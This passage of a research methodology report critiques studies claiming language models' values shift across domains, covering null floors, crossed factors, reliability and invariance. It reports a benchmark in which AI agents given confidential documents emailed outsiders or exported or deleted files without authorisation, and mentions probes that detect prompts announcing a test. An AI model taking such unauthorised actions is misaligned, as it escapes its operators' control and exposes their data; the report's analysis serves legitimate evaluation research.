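Limited data make measured profiles differ even when the true ones are identical, so in a study of this size the analysis would attribute some of the model-specific signal to the instrument even if the instrument made no difference. To estimate how much, Hung simulated 200 studies with the same number of models, instruments, outcomes and repeats. In each simulation, a model had one set of preferences that determined its answers to all five instruments. The analysis attributed 27.8% of the model-specific signal to the instrument on average, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%. Noise is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the 87.6% share in the actual study.

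A domain study can construct the same kind of null floor:

1. Fit the model to the real answers.
2. Set the domain effect to zero and keep every other estimate, including the spread of scenarios and wordings.
3. Simulate many complete datasets with the same numbers of scenarios, wordings, formats and repeats.
4. Run the whole analysis on each, including any step that picks out the largest gap.
5. Compare the measured gap with the 95th percentile of the simulated ones.

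The fourth step matters most when a study has many domains and values, because the largest of 50 random gaps can look like a real effect. To test whether a gap varies across surface factors more than noise would explain, researchers can instead keep the domain effect and remove the domain-by-surface interactions. A floor applies only to the design that produced it, so Hung's 36.5% can't serve as the floor for a domain study.

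Floors can also be close to the published result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes, which use a pattern in a model's internal activity to separate prompts that announce a test from prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël rebuilt one published probe with its labels shuffled, so that it contained no information about testing. In eight comparisons, the shuffled probes reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

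### Crossed factors treated as one

Crossing three wordings with three formats gives nine versions of each question, but these are not independent because they share wordings and formats. If one format happens to favour honesty in medicine, it does so in all three versions that use it. Analysing the nine versions as independent therefore makes the results look more reliable than they are.

Treating prompts that share wording as independent can make a measurement look much more reliable than it is. Noël combined six descriptions of a test with six descriptions of ordinary use, and built a probe from each of the 36 pairs for four sizes of one language model. When Noël treated the pairs as 36 independent prompts, the estimated reliability of differences between the four models was 0.629. With separate terms for the two sets of descriptions, it was 0.257.

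The size of the error follows from the degrees of freedom, which are one less than the number of levels. Six descriptions have five and 36 pairs have 35, so the flat analysis counts only 5/35, or one seventh, of the error that each set of descriptions contributes. It then credits the missing six sevenths to the models. In general, it inflates the variance of interest by:

(1 − df_a/df_t) × σ²_a/n_a + (1 − df_b/df_t) × σ²_b/n_b

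Here a and b are the two factors, n is the number of levels a factor has, df_t is the number of combinations minus one, and σ² measures how much the results of interest change with that factor.

In the invented domain example, with three wordings and three formats, df_a and df_b are 2 and df_t is 8. The inflation is 0.75 × 0.02/3 + 0.75 × 0.06/3 = 0.02. The flat analysis would estimate the domain-by-value variance as 0.06 instead of 0.04, and the coefficient as 0.78 (0.06 / 0.0771) instead of 0.52. A reader who saw only a list of nine prompts could not detect the mistake, so studies should publish which wording and format each version combines.

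### How far to trust a reliability coefficient

Reliability coefficients are uncertain, especially with few models or domains. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of agent software. The reliability of a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which includes both a useless measure and a very good one. For Hung's 0.348, the published variance components and degrees of freedom imply a rough interval of 0.03 to 0.57, assuming normally distributed errors. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculates its coefficients from many plausible sets of variance components, which gives an interval automatically. Domain studies should do the same, because three or four domains are usually too few to estimate a coefficient precisely.

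The coefficient also depends on which domains a study includes. If the domains in the invented example were more alike, with a domain-by-value variance of 0.02, the coefficient would fall from 0.52 to 0.35 even if every source of error stayed the same. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this for a language model that marks short answers. In simulations with the model's error rate fixed at 4.7%, a standard reliability statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A low coefficient can therefore mean that the domains are similar rather than that the measurement is bad. Readers can tell which explanation applies if the study reports the variance components with the coefficient.

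A high coefficient may likewise reflect what the study kept constant. Noël found 12 ways to carry out the published probe method that all fit its description but differed in details such as how to treat blank spaces. Reliability was 0.526 with those details fixed and 0.041 when Noël treated them as another facet. In a value study, the system prompt, the software that sends the questions and the program that codes the answers could have similar effects. If these never vary, the analysis counts their influence on the domain gap as part of the domain effect.

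### Dividing a fixed number of questions

The variance components also show how to allocate a fixed number of answers. All the designs below use 450 answers per value per domain, and the coefficients come from the invented components.

| Scenarios | Wordings | Formats | Repeats | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 450 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.65 |

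Asking each question once and replacing the repeats with new scenarios and formats raises the coefficient from 0.52 to 0.65 without requiring more answers. Writing and checking 25 scenarios per domain takes more work, though, and there may not be six sensible formats.

If they don't, a narrower claim may be better than a larger study. Suppose the researcher only wants to know how value profiles differ between domains in forced choices. The 0.06 for format then counts as part of what the study measures instead of as error. With ten scenarios, three wordings and 15 repeats, the coefficient is 0.10 / 0.117, or 0.85. The result would be dependable for forced choices but would not show how the model responds when it can answer freely.

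Tests on real data support varying questions and prompts over repeating them. Messing compared ways of using a fixed number of calls to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan based on variance components. The plan added new questions first, then new prompts once the questions ran out. In Noël's study, unlimited test items would have raised reliability only from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would have raised it to 0.541.

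However, the largest component differs from task to task. Messing found that wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall score on a safety benchmark in which language models judged the replies. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8%, and their disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Domain studies that code open answers should therefore include several coders or scorers in the pilot.

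A pilot can be small, but it has to cross all the factors the main study might vary, with at least two levels of each and two repeats. Researchers should also check every version before trusting the variance components. One of Messing's five MMLU prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many replies to be cut off before they gave an answer. Without that prompt, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Including it and marking the incomplete replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

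### Equal rankings and comparable levels

Even a perfectly reliable measure may lack measurement invariance, so that the same leaning produces different scores in different domains. Psychologists usually test invariance with an equation that Sühr and colleagues apply to language models:

score = α + λ × leaning + noise

The intercept α raises or lowers every score, and the loading λ sets how much the score changes with the leaning. In this invented example, three models have the same leaning towards candour in every domain, but α and λ differ.

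| Model | True leaning | Finance: α = 0, λ = 1 | Medicine: α = 10, λ = 1 | Law: α = 30, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 80 | 65 |

The models rank in the same order in all three domains, and the correlations between domains are perfect. But the scores show differences between domains that aren't real. Every model appears 10 points more candid in medicine than in finance, and model A appears more candid in law than in finance, while model C appears less candid.

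If only the loadings are equal, as in finance and medicine here, the measure has metric invariance. If the intercepts are also equal, it has scalar invariance. According to *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), metric invariance is enough to compare how variables relate to each other, but comparing averages requires scalar invariance. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports metric but not scalar invariance between men and women in questionnaire answers simulated by a language model. Requiring equal loadings barely changed an index of how well the statistical model fitted, from 0.954 to 0.953. Requiring equal intercepts too lowered it to 0.932, a drop about twice the 0.01 that researchers often allow.

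Surface factors can change both α and λ. A phrase that makes secrecy sound petty in the medical scenarios raises α for candour there. A strong pull towards the first option lowers λ even when the order is balanced, which is why the measured gap in the first section was smaller than the real one. Such biases can affect answers more than the content of the questions does. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison across 29 questionnaires in which response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in language models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three models tended to agree both with statements of a personality trait and with their opposites. Their answers could still look highly consistent by a standard measure of reliability.

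The usual tests of invariance need many respondents, and a study of ten models has too few. Researchers can instead add control scenarios whose answer should not depend on the domain. In the siblings scenario, for instance, the sister could give the professional permission to tell her brother everything. If a model still appears much less candid in finance than in medicine, the financial questions are probably measuring something besides the weight it gives to confidentiality. Passing this check doesn't prove invariance, because nearly all the answers may be candid, which would make a difference between domains hard to detect.

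Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. Didenko and colleagues cite this view from cross-cultural research, where even questionnaires designed for people often fail the test. The view is reasonable if the claim is that one model is more candid than another in both medicine and finance, because a shift that affects all models equally doesn't change their order. But if the claim is that one model is 10 points more candid in medicine than in finance, a 10-point difference in α between the two domains would produce exactly the same result.

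## Judging published claims of domain-specific values

Researchers who report that a model's values change between domains have seldom also varied wording, option order and format. Their results can still be informative, because a reader can check which controls are missing and estimate how large an artifact each omission could have produced.

### Six questions to ask

The methods in the earlier sections lead to a short checklist:

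1. Does each domain have many different scenarios, not counting paraphrases and repeats?
2. Does each question appear in both option orders within every domain?
3. Does each scenario appear in several wordings, with the same set of wordings in every domain?
4. Did the researchers use more than one response format?
5. Do they report how the gap between domains changes with wording, order and format?
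6. Do their error margins treat the scenario, not the single answer, as the unit of analysis?

A missing control doesn't refute a claim, because adding it might have made little difference. But one serious flaw can leave a claim unproven. For example, the negation study by Elkins and Chun has only two dilemmas per domain.

The table applies the checklist to four studies that compare domains, three of which appear earlier in this report. The fourth, *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026), gave AI agents confidential company documents from 16 fields and recorded whether the agents went beyond their instructions.

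| | Didenko and colleagues | Lee | Keluskar and colleagues | Yamani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 7 | 7 | 16 | 4 |
| Scenarios per domain | 32 | 2,025 per model, written by that model | 8 | A named context or one application |
| Both orders in each domain | No | Balanced over the whole set | Not reported | Random order |
| Several wordings | No | New stories, one prompt | No | Synonyms, but not by domain |
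| Response formats | Forced choice | Forced choice | Tool use | Selection, rating, trade-off, ranking |
| Domain-by-surface interactions | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Unit of analysis | Scenario | Single answer | No margins for domains | Repeated run |

### A benchmark that crosses theme with role

Didenko and colleagues controlled the content of their scenarios more tightly than the other three. Their benchmark, GYROval, covers two dimensions from Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's work on the World Values Survey. One runs from sacred to secular values and the other from obedient to emancipative values. Each scenario offers two legitimate courses of action, and the score is the share of answers at the secular or emancipative end.

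The design crosses three factors:

- **Theme:** arts, education, family, lifestyle, science, wellness and work.
- **Decision role:** the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges someone else's behaviour.
- **Value facet:** agnosticism, relativism, scepticism and defiance on the secular dimension, and autonomy, choice, equality and voice on the emancipative one.

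This gives 7 × 4 × 8 = 224 combinations with one scenario each, so every theme has 32 scenarios, 16 per dimension. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and three experts screened them. Twenty models then answered each scenario 30 or 50 times at temperature 0, where a model nearly always repeats its most probable answer.

Every theme contains the same mix of roles and facets, so differences in that mix can't explain a gap between themes. Models chose the secular or emancipative option 79.7% of the time when judging someone else and 57.3% when acting as an agent. If a benchmark asked for judgments about family life but actions at work, the difference in roles alone could produce a gap of about 22 points between the two themes.

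Averaged over all models and both dimensions, the score was 75.6% for family, 75.3% for wellness, 57.8% for work and 54.9% for science. The spread from highest to lowest is 20.7 points, or 0.207 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1. Didenko and colleagues give no error margin for this spread, and chance alone would produce some spread among seven averages. If all seven themes had the same true average and scores varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 25 points, the averages would typically span about 12 points, and would span more than 18 in only one study in 20. With a standard deviation of 35 points, those figures rise to 17 and 26. The higher standard deviation is plausible because models at temperature 0 rarely change their answers and often agree with one another, which pushes the scores of many scenarios towards 0% or 100%. The theme effect is therefore likely but not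 certain. Calculating the actual standard deviation from the models' answers would settle the question, but the researchers have released only the scenarios.

The researchers note that CDEval, an earlier benchmark with the same seven themes, found similar spreads for GPT-4, of 18.7 and 26.6 points on two other cultural dimensions. This is weaker support than it seems, because similar spreads don't mean that the same themes scored high or low, and CDEval used the same kind of two-option item.

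The benchmark also did not match the themes for stakes, which alone moved scores by about ten points in the *CONTEXTADAPT* experiment. It has only one story for each combination of theme, role and facet, so there is no way to separate the effect of a theme from the effect of anything else its stories share.

The benchmark handles the last item on the checklist well. A typical model gave 6,750 answers, which carry about as much information as 227 independent ones. Eleven models also answered the scenarios in Russian, giving 22 comparisons between languages, one for each model and dimension. After correction for multiple tests, 11 of the differences were significant when the researchers treated every answer as independent, but none was when they used the scenario as the unit of analysis.

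### What a stability ceiling measures

The 20.7-point spread is a shift in the average across all models. Themes might also change which models score highest, so Didenko and colleagues ranked the 20 models within each theme and calculated the average rank correlation between themes. The average correlation was 0.413 on the secular dimension and 0.592 on the emancipative one.

These correlations look low, but they would fall somewhat below 1 even if theme had no effect, because each theme's ranking rests on a different set of 16 scenarios per dimension. The researchers therefore estimated a stability ceiling, the agreement they would expect if every model kept the same leaning in all themes. They shuffled scenarios between themes within matched blocks, so that each "theme" became an arbitrary mixture, then recalculated the average correlation, and repeated this 800 times. The ceiling works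 like the null floors in the previous section, except that here a real effect produces a result below the simulated range.

| Dimension | Observed agreement | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Percentile among shuffled datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 0.413 | 0.436 | 95% | 29 |
| Emancipative | 0.592 | 0.685 | 86% | 1.2 |

On the secular dimension, 29% of the shuffled datasets showed less agreement than the real one, so there is no sign that the models' ranking changes with the theme. On the emancipative dimension, only about one in 80 showed less agreement, which is fairly good evidence that some models are relatively more emancipative in certain themes than in others.

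The secular result is weak evidence that theme makes no difference, because a difference would be hard to detect with a ceiling of only 0.436. If these correlations behave like ordinary reliabilities, using 64 scenarios per theme and dimension instead of 16 would raise the ceiling to about 0.76. The result also depends on which models are included. Among the 11 models that completed every condition, agreement on the secular dimension was only 74% of its ceiling.

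Decision role changed the order of the models more than theme did. Agreement between roles was 82% of its ceiling on the emancipative dimension and 62% on the secular one, both at or below the 0.1st percentile. Specifying the role is therefore even more important than specifying the theme when claiming that one model is more secular than another.

Comparing rank agreement with a ceiling can't detect a shift that all the models share. If every model were 20 points more emancipative in family life than at work, the two rankings would still agree perfectly. The comparison also can't show why the order changed, since a surface factor that affects some models more in one theme would lower agreement just as a real difference in values would.

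### What a single option order puts at risk

All 20 models saw the options in the same order. Didenko and colleagues identified the secular or emancipative option with a program that looks for telltale words, and the program could classify 141 items. That option came second in 129 of them (91.5%). The second option was also about six characters longer on average and contained nearly twice as many hedging words. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but its records omit the number of items, the models tested and the size of any effect.

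In the published figures, the share of answers that picked the second option is within 0.2 points of the value score in every theme. Such a close match would be surprising if the scoring had reversed 12 or more items. Either the program misclassified those items or the scores count the second option throughout. In both cases, "more emancipative" means almost the same thing as "more likely to pick the second option".

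The absolute levels are the most vulnerable to option-order bias. A model with no preference that picked the second option 60% of the time would score about 60%, and would look the same in the data as a model with mildly secular and emancipative values.

The model rankings could also be distorted if some models favor the second option more strongly than others. An extra 10 points of this bias would add about 10 points to a model's score. Scores range from 55.1% to 83.9%, so this could reorder models in the middle of the table but would be unlikely to swap the highest and lowest. A model with the same bias in every theme would also score higher in all of them, which could make the rankings look more stable than the values are and partly explain why they agree across themes better than chance. The ceiling doesn't correct for this, since the shuffled datasets contain the same bias.

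The gap between themes is safer, because a constant pull towards the second option cancels if the slots are equally unbalanced in every theme. Position could explain the whole 20.7-point gap only if the pull were 21 to 25 points stronger for family scenarios than for scientific ones, averaged over 20 models. Blumer and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's positional bias differed by 19 points between names and numbers, but an average difference of that size across 20 models seems unlikely. Position could still account for part of the gap, and so could hedging if the second option is more hedged in some themes than in others. The scenarios are public, so anyone can compare the length and hedging of the options across themes.

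The reordering on the emancipative dimension can't come from a bias that stays constant within each model, but it could come from one that varies with both model and theme. Ruling this out would require repeating the test with the options reversed.

Using one prompt template mainly makes the levels and rankings less reliable. Didenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which model rankings agreed only weakly across prompt templates on ten of 25 tasks. Because every theme used the same template, its average effect cancels out of the gap between themes, but any effect that differs between themes would remain. Their confidence intervals account for variation across scenarios but not across prompts. The study used only forced choice, so its claims apply only to that format.

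### Dilemmas that each model writes for itself

The Authority Stack study by Lee is far larger. It includes 366,120 forced choices about values, types of evidence and sources of information, of which 113,400 concern values, excluding retests. Eight models chose between every pair of Schwartz's ten values in seven domains, at three levels of severity and with three deadlines. The pairs and nominal stakes are the same in every domain, so they rule out two common causes of a false gap between domains.

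The prompt named the domain, the two values and the conditions, and asked the model to write a concrete dilemma and then choose option A or B. Each model did this five times per condition. Lee chose this method so that no outside author could make one value sound more sympathetic, but the model can still slant the dilemmas it writes, and can do so differently in each domain.

Claude Haiku 4.5's results for healthcare show why such claims are hard to judge. Besides the large rise in hedonism described in the first section, self-direction rose by 8.5 points compared with the model's average over all domains. Achievement fell by 10.8 points, benevolence by 10.4, conformity by 10.0 and security by 9.3. Lee suggests that healthcare makes patient autonomy and quality of life more important. That is plausible, but the model may instead have written different kinds of story for healthcare. A conflict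 between hedonism and achievement might be about pain relief in a hospital but a long lunch in an office, and anyone could favour the pain relief without ranking pleasure higher in medicine.

The ten shifts also depend on each other, because every win for one value is a loss for another and the changes must sum to about zero. Hedonism's 21.2-point rise lowers the other nine values by 2.4 points each on average. Comparing healthcare with the overall average slightly understates the differences, since healthcare is one of the seven domains in that average. Hedonism is about 25 points higher in healthcare than the average of the other six domains.

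The published intervals for top-ranked values, typically 0.5 to 1.5 points either way, match what you would get if every answer were independent. Within healthcare, each value has 405 answers, but these come from only 81 combinations of opposing value, severity and deadline, with five answers each. If the five answers to each combination were identical, the margin would be about 11 points for hedonism and 10 for self-direction. The true margins are smaller because the five answers vary and the design covers every opposing value. The rise in hedonism is clearly larger than noise even with the 11-point margin, but the rise in self-direction is not with the 10-point margin.

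The study varied the story but used one system prompt, one response format and one pair of labels. It balanced the order of the values over the whole set, but the paper doesn't report whether the order was balanced within healthcare. The five stories aren't paraphrases of each other, since a new story can change the people, the facts and the likely consequences.

All five answers agreed in 57.4% to 69.2% of the conditions tested, depending on the model. Even if each answer matched the model's usual choice 90% of the time, all five would agree in only about 59% of conditions. When Lee repeated the same prompts three to four weeks later, 91.7% to 98.6% of answers stayed the same, so most of the variation comes from the stories and not from chance. Lee also reports that at least three of the five answers agreed in every condition and takes this as a sign of stable preferences, but at least three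 of five answers must agree when there are only two options.

The strongest evidence for a domain effect comes from defence. In all eight models, security won more often there than overall, by 3 to 9 points. Each model wrote its own dilemmas, so a quirk of one model's stories can't explain the result. However, the domain is called "Defense/National Security" and the value is called "Security", so models may partly have matched the words. Describing the value without naming it, for instance as keeping people safe and society stable, would test this.

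Researchers could separate the effect of the stories from the models' priorities by having every model answer dilemmas written by all eight models. If Claude Haiku 4.5 still favoured hedonism more in healthcare when other models had written the cases, its own choice of stories could not explain this. The scenario texts are not public, so outside researchers can't run this check on the original material.

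### Agents that find wrongdoing

Keluskar and colleagues measured actions instead of stated choices. They told agents to summarise internal documents and write logs. Each of the 16 domains had four documents that revealed wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicine, and four with the same structure but no wrongdoing. An agent counted as misaligned if it emailed an outsider, such as a regulator or journalist, or took another unauthorised action, such as exporting or deleting files. Twelve models processed each document five times.

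Misaligned behaviour was most common in scenarios about the environment (42.5%), car manufacturing (40.2%) and biotechnology (37.1%), and least common in those about education research (24.8%) and labour rights (24.4%). The researchers suggest that safety training has made models more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others.

Eight documents per domain are too few to support this. A domain's 480 runs would give a margin of error of about 4 points if they were independent, but the runs all concern the same eight documents. If the rate of misaligned behaviour varied between documents of the same type with a standard deviation of 15 points, sixteen domains with identical true rates would typically span about 19 points from highest to lowest, slightly more than the 18.1 points observed. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a span that wide would occur by chance in fewer than one study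 in 20. Since the paper gives no error margins for the domain rates, readers can't tell which case applies.

The study did not vary any surface factor. All the agents had the same system prompt, each document had one version, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the documents. The paper doesn't report varying the order in which agents saw their tools, the closest equivalent to option order. The tools themselves differed between domains, so one domain may have offered more tempting ways to break the rules. Nothing indicates that the researchers matched the severity of the wrongdoing across domains.

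The domain rates also appear to combine results from incriminating and harmless documents. Agents misbehaved in 19.1% of runs even when a document contained nothing improper. A domain in which they often used unauthorised tools for no good reason would therefore rank high, even if wrongdoing made little difference there. Subtracting the rate for harmless documents from the rate for incriminating ones in each domain would better measure how strongly agents respond to wrongdoing.

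If safety training caused the domain pattern, the pattern should be weaker in models with less of that training. Four of the 12 models were versions from which other developers had removed much of it. The paper charts results by domain for only two of the four pairs of original and modified models, Mistral-24B and Gemma-12B, and only for the ten domains in which behaviour varied most. It doesn't report a test of whether the pattern weakens in the modified versions.

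The benchmark gives much better evidence about the effect of document content than about the effect of domain. Misaligned behaviour rose from 19.1% with harmless documents to 47.5% with incriminating ones. Each domain contained both types in the same format, so neither domain nor format can easily explain that difference.

### When ratings rise together

Yamani and colleagues controlled more surface factors but used far fewer cases. They randomised the options and posed each trade-off in both directions, such as gaining privacy at the expense of fairness and the reverse. They also replaced the names of values with synonyms, and the five most-selected values stayed the same in seven of eight models. But they ran the synonym test without any context, so it shows that the overall selection is stable but not whether the differences between contexts are.

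Models rated most values "extremely important" for medical software. For music or video streaming, only performance received that rating in more than half of answers. Much of this difference is a general rise in the ratings, which is not a domain effect. But some of the order of the values also changed. In certain commercial contexts, ratings for human autonomy and fairness fell more than ratings for performance.

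The results depended heavily on the task. Performance was not among the five values models chose from a list of 12, but it came first when they rated values in context. Because the rating task changed the format and also added a context, the effects of the two are hard to separate. Still, a study with only one of these tasks would have given a very different picture of the models' values. The task of ranking software requirements used only one application for each context, such as a glucose monitor for medicine. The main analysis also used only the eight most consistent of 23 models, so it probably understates how much surface factors matter for models in general.

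### Does context matter more than wording?

Didenko and colleagues cite *LLMs Contain Multitudes* for the finding that the context a model works in affects its preferences more than paraphrasing does, and they call this consistent with their own 22-point gap between decision roles. But their benchmark used only one wording, so it can't confirm that context has the larger effect.

The original experiment used identical questions in five settings: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script and a version with no context. A line at the top named the task, and a line after the options contained an instruction to reason within that task before choosing. The model had to choose between two countries on traits such as better "vibes", cooler people or a longer life expectancy. For each trait, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed between each pair of settings.

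The direct comparison with wording covers only Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

| What changed | Significant differences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Sampling temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

About 5% of such tests would be significant by chance. The table counts significant results, not the size of the shifts. The 60 context comparisons also overlap because they reuse the same five contexts. Even so, the contrast with paraphrasing is large. Across all five models, 37% of the context comparisons were significant, so Llama's response to context was not unusual.

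Discarded answers complicate the result for some models. The test kept only choices that stayed the same when the researchers reversed the options. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 92% of choices passed this filter without a context but only 72% did in the Reddit setting, so part of the apparent change could come from differences in which choices were kept. A comparison that included every choice would show whether it does.

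A second experiment came closer to measuring value priorities. The five models chose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 50, such as saving a life, receiving money, protecting animals or preventing the model's own shutdown. The broad order hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly in at least one of the ten pairs of contexts. Outcomes about human life shifted by 2.9 places on average and world events by 1.4. This difference may have little to do with context, because outcomes that are nearly tied change places more easily. The human-life outcomes included closely similar ones, such as one death averted in each of seven world regions, while the world events ranged from a cure for Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war.

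The study establishes less about domain effects than its title might suggest. Its contexts are writing tasks, and the researchers left out medical and legal texts. A video script also differs from a news article in tone, audience and point of view, so the large effect of context has no single identified cause. Keeping the question identical is still a useful method. Researchers could place one dilemma in a hospital newsletter and a company newsletter, with several paraphrases of each, and compare the effect of the setting with the effect of the wording. This would show whether a professional setting changes the answer when the facts stay the same. Scenarios that take place in a hospital or company would still be needed, because they also bring in professional duties.

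*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* changes the facts in 302 dilemmas where one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a kidnapper to save hostages. The researchers added a clause about the benefits of breaking the rule, added a vivid description of suffering, or replaced strangers with the reader's family. Across 22 models, most of the resulting shifts made the rule-breaking option 5 to 15 points more likely.

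The measurement does well on much of the checklist. Each figure averages three ways of asking the question, two option orders and ten repeats, and the error margins come from resampling scenarios. So the reported shifts are unlikely to come from option order or from one form of the question. But the main results average over these factors, so they don't show whether context had a larger effect than wording.

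The researchers also acknowledge that they included no morally irrelevant edits as a control. Two of their three edits add text that always supports breaking the rule. Adding a neutral clause of the same length would show how much of the shift comes from the content. In a survey of 132 people, family ties produced the largest shift, at 12.2 points, and stated benefits the smallest, at 8.3. Most models, by contrast, responded most strongly to stated benefits.

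The dataset groups its dilemmas by moral rule and has no domain factor, so it can't show that models weigh values differently in medicine and business. But shifts of 5 to 15 points are large enough to produce a false gap between domains if one domain's scenarios include family ties or vivid suffering more often than another's.
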